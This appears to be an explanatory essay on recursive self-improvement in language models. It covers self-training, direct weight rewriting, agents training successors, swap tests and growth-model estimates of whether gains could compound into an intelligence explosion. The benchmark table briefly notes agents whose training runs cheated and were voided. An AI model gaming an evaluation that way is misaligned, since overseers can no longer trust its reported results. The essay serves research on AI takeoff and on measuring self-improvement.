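# Whether AI models that edit their own weights could compound their capability gains

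## How a model can change its own weights, and what would count as compounding

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes a system better at producing further improvements. Computer scientists discussed the idea for decades before language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, made it possible to attempt. Some models now write the examples they learn from, some choose the settings of their own training runs, and in November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois and other universities showed a model rewriting the numbers inside its own network. If each such change left the model better at making the next one, the gains could compound, perhaps faster than developers could check them. But the term "self-improvement" is used for several different things, and a model can keep improving for many rounds without its gains compounding.

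### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns a text into a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The calculations use stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) describes parameters as learnable variables that training adjusts to optimise the model's performance.

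A toy model with one weight, w, has to complete "7 × 8 =" and can answer only 56 or 54. It answers 56 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so at w = −1 it is right 27% of the time. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually −ln p, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. In gradient descent, a program computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope here is −(1 − p), or −0.73. The size of the step is the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, w rises from −1 to −0.27 and p rises to 43%. A second step brings p to 57%. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once, averaging over many examples.

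Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, starting from weights that already work. A well-known hazard is that training on something new can destroy earlier abilities or knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the toy model used the same w to answer "9 × 6 =", where 54 is right. Every step that improved its answer to 7 × 8 would have made its answer to 9 × 6 worse.

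Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and low-rank adapters avoid most of that burden. The method freezes an original matrix (a rectangular table of weights) W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096 (a rank of 8), the adapter holds 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, explains that B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and that BA can be added into W afterwards, so the adapted model takes no more computation to run. Updates this small let an experimenter try many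 and discard most of them.

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. Suppose the toy model earns 1 for saying 56 and 0 for saying 54. When it says 56, the simplest form of the method moves w by the reward times (1 − p), the same 0.73 as before. When it says 54, w stays the same. At p = 27%, roughly one attempt in four changes w, but at p = 0.01% almost none would. So a bare right-or-wrong reward mostly strengthens what the model can already do some of the time.

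A verifier is whatever judges an output, whether a program, a reference answer, a person or another model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use the word only for checkers with guarantees of soundness and call the others judges. The wider sense is more convenient for comparing systems, provided one asks each time whether the verdict contains information the model did not generate. Such information is called an external signal. Reference answers, test results and a proof checker's rulings provide it, but the model's opinion of its own work does not. Held-out tasks are test tasks that played no part in making or choosing an update. A model that has practised 7 × 8 will pass a test on 7 × 8, so only products it has not practised can show whether it got better at multiplication.

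### Four routes to a changed model

Training on filtered outputs is the oldest of the current routes. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with problems with known answers and a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and a program kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Fine-tuning on that reasoning produced a new model, which generated the next batch. As they point out, this approximates reinforcement learning, since discarding a wrong attempt amounts to giving it a reward of zero. It also has the same weakness as the toy example, because a problem the model always fails contributes nothing. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, let it reason backwards, and then trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Each round of training restarted from the original weights to avoid overfitting, but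 used data from the latest model.

A model can also write a self-edit, which is training data or instructions for updating its own weights. For example, given a page of multiplication facts, a model might write "eight sevens are 56" and "56 divided by 8 is 7" as training data, and pick a learning rate for the update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) observes that a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, but that existing systems restrict it to data and settings and leave the update rule fixed. SEAL, the best-known of these systems, has the same restrictions. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe how they used reinforcement learning to train the model in SEAL to write self-edits that raise its score after the update.

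In direct rewriting, the model changes its weights without training. In the toy case, it would read w = −1 and write w = 1, which takes p to 73%. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave a model its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its own weights. The session blocked gradients and optimisers. One supplied tool computes W − αuuᵀW, which reduces the matrix W's contribution along a chosen direction u in the network's internal signals by a fraction α. The model could run itself up to 20 times. For example, it could answer the same problems with the same random seeds before and after an edit, so that differences were due more to the edit than to luck.

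An agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools, can handle the whole process of training another model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one AI chip. The agents had to find data, choose a method and submit a trained model. In March 2026 the best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. By November *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system built for the purpose, had reached 39%, compared with 51% for the versions tuned by the base models' developers. These agents trained a different, smaller model, so none of them changed itself. In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, each accepted version of the system carries out the next round of changes to that system.

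The routes differ in how much people still decide.

| Route | Who supplies the goal | Where the score comes from | Who decides to keep the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on filtered outputs (Zelikman and colleagues) | Researchers, who choose the problems | Reference answers | A fixed filter on outputs; researchers stop when scores level off |
| Writing training data and settings (Zweiger and colleagues) | Researchers, who choose the tasks | Known answers, compared with the updated model's | A fixed rule that reinforces self-edits which helped |
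| Direct rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | Researchers, who ask for fewer failed answers at no cost in accuracy | Reference answers to practice problems | The model, which submits or withdraws its edit |
| Agent trains another model (Rank and colleagues) | Researchers, who name the model and benchmark | The agent's own trials, then a held-out test | The agent picks what to submit; a judge model voids runs that cheated |
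| Agent trains its successor (Qu and colleagues) | Researchers or the agent, depending on the setting | The agent's own trials; benchmark feedback in one setting only | The agent submits; a controller program accepts any valid version that runs |

The system in the last row leaves the most decisions to the agent. In one setting, the agent even chooses what to improve, and the controller never requires a better score before it accepts a new version. A new version can therefore be worse than the one before it. In a run aimed at factual knowledge, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

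All of these routes alter weights, but much of the work on self-improving agents instead alters the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that let a model act as an agent. If the toy model were a real language model, adding the line "7 × 8 = 56" to its prompt would probably let it answer correctly with no change to its weights. STOP, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) discusses as an early self-modifying agent, edits the code around a language model and leaves the model fixed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that additions to a harness take up space in the model's input at every use, and the ability is gone when the harness is not loaded, whereas a change to the weights stays and requires nothing extra per answer. Reports of self-improvement often mix the two. The run by Qu and colleagues with no prescribed direction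 raised GPQA Diamond accuracy from 65.2% to 73.2% through one harness revision and no change to the weights.

### Five claims about a loop that improves a model

Suppose a model gets 50% of a set of arithmetic problems right, then scores 55%, 60% and 65% after three successive rounds of self-training. Would these gains count as compounding?

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) build on a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, to separate five claims that people might base on such a result: a better product, accumulation over rounds, repeatability, improver gain and compounding. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a loop can satisfy a later claim on this list and fail an earlier one.

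A better product means that the final model beats the initial one on held-out tasks, with the same computing budget per answer and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of whatever guided the loop. Without held-out tasks, selection alone can produce an apparent gain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tries 99 changes, none of them a real improvement, and keeps one whenever its score beats the current best. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop accepts about four changes on average, and the reported score rises by about 2.5 times the noise in one measurement. On a test of 625 questions, with half of them answered correctly, that noise is about 2 points, so the score would rise by about 5 points with no real improvement. A grader that shares the loop's errors can also show a false gain. In one self-play study they cite, the model's own judge accepted more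 and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed the same.

Accumulation means that performance rises across the rounds. Showing it requires scoring each retained version on one fixed, held-out set. A test only at the end cannot show it, because a single lucky update may have produced the entire gain. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise requires several successive improvements within a run, since one favourable rewrite cannot show that the loop keeps finding them. If the scores of 55, 60 and 65 come from held-out problems and a sound grader, the example meets both the product and accumulation criteria.

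Showing that the loop is repeatable requires at least two independent reruns of the whole loop from the same starting point, with the spread between them reported. Retesting the finished model with other random seeds only measures how consistent that one model is. The example is a single run, so it provides no evidence about whether the loop is repeatable.

### The swap test

The remaining two claims require examining the improver, the system or procedure that proposes and makes the updates. An improver gain occurs when a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one, given the same starting system and the same budget. Three rounds of 5-point gains cannot establish an improver gain, because each round changed the model that received the update and may also have changed the improver that made it.

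An improver that never changes could produce these scores. A fixed program that filters answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones might add 5 points to a model that scores 50%, then 5 more once the model scores 55%. In a robotics example, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a fixed improver, made up of a model with its prompts and tools, repeatedly revises a package of robot skills. The scores also fit an improver that gets better while the problems get harder, or one that gets worse while the model becomes easier to improve. Comparing improvers on systems with the same starting score would not settle which explanation is right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine two systems, A and B, that both score zero, where any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Someone who saw an early improver work on A and a later one work on B would wrongly conclude that the later one was better by 0.7.

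A swap test shows whether the improver itself has become better. The experimenter takes the original improver (I₀) and the one from after round three (I₃), applies each to its own copy of the same starting model with the same budget, and scores both successors on held-out tasks. If g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on starting system s, the improver gain is g(s, I₃) − g(s, I₀). Suppose both copies start at 50%. If both improvers bring them to 55%, there is no improver gain. If the original reaches 55% and the later one 58%, the gain is 3 points. Both arms need repeated runs, since one pair of successors could differ by chance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds the condition that the later improver must itself produce a positive gain, because otherwise it could pass just by doing less damage than the original.

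Models that edit their own weights complicate the procedure, since the improver and the model being improved may be the same network. The experimenter then has to separate the two roles by having the round-three model write the training data, or the edit, and applying the update to a fresh copy of the original weights.

A more common experiment runs the loop twice, once with an improver that is allowed to change and once with a frozen one. This measures the effect, over a whole run, of letting the improver change. But the two runs soon have different models, so the experiment may not show which improver would do better on the same model. In their census of published work, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a proper swap test at a matched budget in only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver.

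Compounding further requires the improver to get better by a larger amount each round. Showing this takes a series of swap tests over a stated number of rounds, along with the total computing used, since an improver that needs far more computing each time may gain nothing per unit of computing. Suppose that from the same 50% start, four successive improvers add 5, 6, 8 and 12 points. Each beats its predecessor, by 1, 2 and then 4 points, so the gains compound over those rounds. If they add 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 points instead, each improver is still better than the last, but by less each time. Either series could have produced the original scores of 55, 60 and 65. Even if those scores had risen by 5, 8 and then 12 points, that would not be enough to show compounding, because the model might simply have reached a stage where it was easier to improve.

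Tan and colleagues ran a real swap test. Their improver is a set of policies for choosing and proposing changes to data, harness and weights, and a higher-level process rewrites those policies between rounds. Starting from the same released system with the same budget, the rewritten improver added an average of 7.2 points across four benchmarks and the original added 4.9, an improver gain of 2.3 points. When they continued both runs to a fifth round, the gain per round dropped to 1.4 points with rewriting and 0.7 without. Smaller gains do not by themselves rule out compounding, because there may have been less left to improve. But the swap test covered only one round, so it cannot show whether the improver's advantage was growing.

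## The argument that self-improvement could speed itself up

The argument for runaway self-improvement is about what would happen over many rounds, so a swap test over one round cannot settle it. Early versions of the argument were purely verbal. Later versions quantified it with growth models from economics, and much of the present disagreement is about whether one of the quantities in those models is above or below 1.

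### The early arguments

The best-known form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected machines to design all the later ones.

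The argument has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better one, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restates the argument as a series of generations of machines, each creating a more intelligent one. He closes the gap with an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: if a system's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount.

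Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", dropped Good's requirement that the first machine already surpass every human. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, perhaps starting from minimal intelligence. A neural network would gain little from rewriting its source code alone, though, because the code that runs a language model is short and most of what the model can do depends on its weights. Rewriting the weights directly is therefore the closest current equivalent of a seed AI's method.

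Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the gap in Good's argument as a quantitative question about what returns a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive ability in improving that ability. It illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a chain reaction leads to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how long each generation lasts.

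Yudkowsky sketched a separate argument for each range of k, rather than offering the reactor as evidence about AI. Performance might grow only with the logarithm of effort, so that 1,000 units of work would produce 6.908 units of ability, and reinvesting those would raise the total to only 6.915. Or AI might resemble the world economy, where intelligent agents have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. The argument for a k far above 1 came from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection for each advance in cognitive ability. Humans also could not use their inventions to speed up their neurons or improve their brains' learning algorithms, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky defended this last view, but none of the three arguments draws on observations of a system that edits itself, so they are weak evidence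 about one that does.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, worked on a different problem, which is how a system could know that a change to itself is an improvement. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that making the change now serves its goal better than continuing to search. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a single theorem of this kind covers every level of self-improvement, because it accounts for all the consequences of the rewrite, including later rewrites. The machine therefore needs no further proof that its new search method is sound.

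In the toy model with one weight and one question, a line of arithmetic proves that w = 1 is better than w = −1. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a network with billions of weights and an open-ended range of questions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every change, whether the change helps. Current systems test their changes instead, so they can keep accepting changes that make them worse, whereas a Gödel machine would stop changing once it could find no more proofs.

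### The premises

Together, these texts give an argument with six premises. The premises marked "weights" take a particular form when a model edits its own weights.

1. An AI system can do at least part of the work of improving AI systems.
2. Improvements from one round carry over into the system that carries out the next. (Weights)
3. Changes that make the system better at its tasks also make it a better improver. (Weights)
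4. The improver gets better faster than further improvements get harder to find.
5. Each round takes little enough time and computing power for many rounds to fit into a short period. (Weights)
6. Any ceiling on improvement is far above the starting point.

If all six hold, progress speeds up until one of them fails.

Changes to weights carry over easily because they stay in the model, but it is less clear that they make the model better at producing further improvements. The model uses the same weights to answer questions and to write the next update, so a change that helps with one job can damage the other, just as learning 7 × 8 damaged the toy model's answer to 9 × 6. Weight editing strengthens the argument most by shortening each round of improvement. Fine-tuning a small adapter can take minutes or hours, whereas developing and training a large model from scratch takes months. The argument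 does not depend on weight editing, however, and could also apply to a system that improved only its harness or one that designed entirely new models.

The premise about better improvers relates to Yampolskiy's (2015) distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. A weak system gets better at its task within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, while a strong one improves its capacity to improve. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language models and agents in the weak class. Similarly, nearly all of the 1,250 papers in Chen and colleagues' survey are about systems that improve against a fixed external standard. So most of the published evidence covers a narrower process than the one Good described.

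### Adding up the gains

The simplest mathematical version supposes that each round's gain is g times the last. If the first gain is 10 points, the total after n rounds is 10(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g). For g below 1 the term gⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 10/(1 − g). That limit is 20 points at g = 0.5 and 100 points at g = 0.9. At g = 1.1 there is no limit: the total is 159 points after ten rounds and 573 after twenty. (The scale has to be open-ended, since a percentage score could not rise that far.)

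The first few rounds can look similar on both sides of the threshold. At g = 0.9 the second gain is 9 points, and at g = 1.1 it is 11. In a single run, the 2 points of noise in a score on 625 questions could easily hide that difference.

The ratio g also combines how good the improver has become with how hard the next gain is to find. The premises keep these two things separate, as do growth models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and harnesses. The crucial quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort on it doubles.

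Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. For the software to become twice as good, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the software also supplies twice as much research per day, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

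At r = 2 that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next takes 71 and the one after that 50, and the times add up to about 341 days however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good within a year, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it first. At r = 1 every doubling takes 100 days. At r = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the doublings take 100, 200 and 400 days. Software still improves without limit, unlike the total at g = 0.5, but by the same absolute amount each day.

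### Estimates of r

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started with an estimate for computer vision from the research group Epoch AI and adjusted it five times. Epoch AI presents its work on returns to research in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

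| Consideration | Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
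| Returns would worsen by about 2030 as the easier ideas ran out | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to individual steps. The factor of 2 for more capable models is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The final figure would be about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7, 1.5 with a factor of 2.5, and 0.6 without the adjustment. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that readers could still mistake the formal presentation for evidence, when some of the inputs were guesses by five employees of AI labs.

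Their forecasts come from a fuller model, which begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. They multiply the exponent in the doubling formula by a number p, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and because research depends on computing power as well as labour. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3, so with r at 1.2 each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. They also assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. It drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress then begins to slow.

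Davidson and Houlden conclude that such an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. The three-year result does not require much compounding. In their median case, the sudden increase in research labour initially makes software progress eight times faster. If it stayed at that speed for a year, the company would make eight years of software progress. They count this as four years of overall AI progress, because software accounts for only half of recent AI progress. So AI progress could become very fast even with r at 1.

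Later work from Epoch AI is less favourable to compounding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. One measured research effort by the number of published papers and gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide uncertainty. But paper counts miss ideas from other fields. For example, language models use a kind of connection between layers that draws heavily on computer vision research.

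Their other estimate used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. In logarithmic terms, those growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, based on its share of spending, so total research input grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. The threefold figure for software efficiency is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one is for the computation needed for training and another is for prices.

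Both groups measured how human researchers improved AI in general, not how well a model improves its own weights. Davidson and Houlden say that they do not model how the AI would make its improvements. The calculations also treat better software mostly as more copies of a researcher. As Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. If a model became more intelligent, and not just cheaper to run, r could be higher or lower.

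### Whether computing power would hold research back

Researchers have to run experiments, which take computing power as well as ideas. If AI multiplied the labour and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have less computing power for experiments. Growth models often represent this by making research output proportional to L^α × K^(1−α), where L is labour and K is computing power. If labour rises 900-fold and computing power stays fixed, research output rises 30-fold when α is a half, but only about 10-fold when α is a third.

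Ho and Whitfill favour multiplying r by about a third when computing power is fixed, because OpenAI spent roughly two-thirds of its research money on computing. This lowers their OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their other central estimates fall below 1 too. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem by multiplying by three-quarters, and this step accounts for more of the difference between the two calculations than any other. Using a third instead, with every other step unchanged, would lower their estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

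Davidson and Houlden defend the milder correction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best current models. As companies bought more chips, they also made those runs larger, so past progress happened without a rise in the number of such experiments they could run. They also regard computing power as less of a constraint on fine-tuning and other work done after the main training run, which is what most self-editing systems do. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

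In a stricter form of the objection, labour can replace computing power only up to a point. If every new idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra researchers beyond some number can only wait for computing power. Ho and Whitfill show that research would then grow only as fast as computing power, and r would no longer matter. However, the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. That history is weaker evidence against the objection if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number has changed much less.

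Some software progress may also have depended on larger hardware or outside data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithms that help more as training runs grow. Neither source would automatically continue to produce gains on fixed hardware. A model that edits its own weights could write its own data, but separate limits apply to how much a model can learn from its own outputs.

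### Whether ideas would run out

Improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Estimates of r already include this effect, because they measure what past researchers achieved with growing effort despite it. Citing it as an objection to an r above 1 would therefore count it twice. A better objection is that the past may be a poor guide. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in AI software, and they lowered r partly for that reason. Ho and Whitfill add that economists designed this kind of model for economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year. It may fail when effort grows a thousandfold.

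How soon ideas run out also depends on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10²⁸ calculations, against roughly 10²⁴ for a human brain learning over a lifetime, which suggests that a 10,000-fold improvement is possible. AI could probably learn even more efficiently than humans do, because a person learns from perhaps a billion moments of experience in 30 years, very few for a brain with about 100,000 billion connections, and spends much of that time on things unrelated to AI research. They say this part of their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

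### The time between rounds

In the simplest growth models, a better system starts helping with research immediately. A real improvement must first go through design, training, testing and any human review. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below one day, there are at most 365 cycles in a year, so if each improvement is finite, the total improvement that year is finite too.

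Progress can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough that their total length is finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. The size of each improvement matters little. Improvements that shrink slowly enough can still add up to an infinite total, but no size of improvement is enough if the rounds stay the same length.

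If each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, progress cannot become infinitely fast, but it can still grow faster than exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that progress would likely begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally slow as it nears a ceiling. The growth rate would rise only during the second phase, but even a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade's worth of progress in a year.

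The loops that could improve an AI differ greatly in length. Inventing a new way to make chips might take decades, and developing a better method for the main training run takes months. A system can update its weights many times a day, and a harness can change in seconds. But the fast loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they may quickly run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same. A model that can fine-tune itself every hour might therefore improve rapidly for a week and then have to wait months for a better base model.

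### Gain, hardness and delay in one model

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines these objections in a single model. In it, x is the capability of the whole process that develops AI, including any people in it. The rate of progress at time t is b × f(x) × e^Φ, where b is the baseline rate of research, f(x) shrinks as ideas get harder to find, and Φ is the boost from AI's own contribution. Φ depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because improvements take a time τ to feed back into research.

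Whether gains compound depends on how a small rise in capability, x, changes the speed of improvement. Such a rise increases potential research productivity at a rate a, but only a fraction χ of that increase remains after evaluation, integration and training. Further progress also gets harder at a rate σ. Burtsev's reproduction number is R = χa/σ. Suppose a small step raises potential productivity by 6%, half of this remains, and the step makes further progress 2% harder. Then R = 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, and small gains grow from cycle to cycle. If only a quarter remained, R would be 0.75 and the gains' effects would fade.

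This is the same threshold as in the earlier models. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, one exponent sets how much a doubling of software increases research, another sets how much harder it makes further progress, and r is the ratio of the two. R equals r if the whole benefit gets through the pipeline. Burtsev's version makes it easier to see that a clever improver can fail to compound its gains simply because its proposals do not pass testing.

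R does not depend on the baseline rate b, so a company that doubles its research budget may progress faster without getting any closer to compounding. The delay τ does not change R either, but it caps the rate at which gains can amplify at ln R/τ. With R at 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a small lead can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how much the company spends. If the cycle took one month and R stayed the same, the lead could grow by at most 50% a month, or about 130-fold in a year. Weight editing might shorten the cycle, although nobody has shown that R would stay the same.

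As capability approaches a fixed ceiling, σ grows without limit and R falls towards zero, so amplification is temporary unless a new approach raises the ceiling. Burtsev simulated this with artificial general intelligence placed halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80% of the way. Without feedback, superintelligence arrived 72 years after artificial general intelligence. Feedback shortened this gap to 53 years even when R peaked at only about 0.2. The gap was 12 years when R peaked at just over 1, and less than six months when it peaked at about 5. Burtsev presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, because no measurements yet constrain a, χ or σ.

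Gains can also spread between companies. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each benefits equally from the other's. Neither lab's gains would compound in isolation, but together the labs have an R of 1.2. An experiment on one isolated model could therefore show fading gains even while gains across AI development as a whole were compounding.

### What measurements would decide the matter

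Researchers cannot infer R from an overall speed-up, such as the one that the evaluation organisation METR has estimated at Anthropic, because larger budgets can also speed up progress. To separate the two sides of R, they would need a wider version of the swap test that applies several improvers to several starting models. Suppose the original improver adds 5 points to the original model and 4 to its successor, at the same cost. Improvement has then become 20% harder. If the next improver adds 6 points to the original model, it is 20% better, but it would probably add only 4.8 to the successor, less than the 5 points gained in the previous round. It would have to be more than 25% better for the gains to grow. Tan and colleagues used only one starting system, so their swap test could not measure how much harder the next gain had become.

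Experimenters would also have to record how long each round takes from proposal to working successor, and what fraction of proposed improvements survives. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning. To help resolve the dispute about computing power, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from data.

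Even good measurements would cover only a limited stretch of progress. An R above 1 for three rounds would show compounding over those rounds, but R could fall below 1 in the fourth. It could also start below 1 and rise later if a new training method made the next improvements easier to find.

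## What theory says about training on one's own outputs

The growth models assume that each round has something to learn from. This is not obvious for a model that trains on its own text, since the text can hardly contain anything the model did not put there. Several mathematical results make this worry precise. They are sound, but the limits they place on such training are weaker than people often suppose.

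### Imitating oneself

The toy model with one weight answers "7 × 8 =" with 56 27% of the time and with 54 otherwise. Suppose it writes a very large number of answers, and a successor trains on all of them, right and wrong. If the successor says 56 with probability r, its average loss is −0.27 ln r − 0.73 ln(1 − r). The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when r is 0.27. A successor that said 56 43% of the time would be right more often, but its loss would be 0.64 because it would match the data less well.

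Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a general formula for the expected loss of a successor trained on the original model's outputs. If Q is the original's distribution over outputs and R is the successor's, the expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the original's outputs are and does not depend on the successor. The divergence D(Q‖R) measures how badly R matches Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor under this loss is an exact copy of the original. If a successor does better than the original, the gain came from something other than imitation, such as a filter that discarded wrong answers.

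Outside data changes the result. Suppose a share α of each round's training data comes from an outside source with distribution P, and the rest comes from the current model, Q. With exact training, the next model is αP + (1 − α)Q, so every round multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − α. If the outside source always answers 56, the toy model starts 73 percentage points short. At α = 0.1, the gap is 66 points after one round. After ten rounds, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original gap remains, and the model is right about 75% of the time. At α = 0, the model never changes. The model never gets past P, and its own outputs only slow it down, because training on P alone would close the gap in one round.

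The gap can close even if the outside share shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, only 1/11 of the gap remains after ten rounds, and the gap eventually closes. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the gap never closes, because these shares have a finite sum, while those in the first series add up to infinity. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this line of work as an impossibility result for self-training without a supply of outside signal that does not vanish. Zenil and colleagues drop that condition as too strong in the current version of their paper.

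### The data processing inequality

These calculations cover only imitation, and a cleverer procedure might extract more from the same outputs. The data processing inequality applies to every procedure. It concerns mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X can influence Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).
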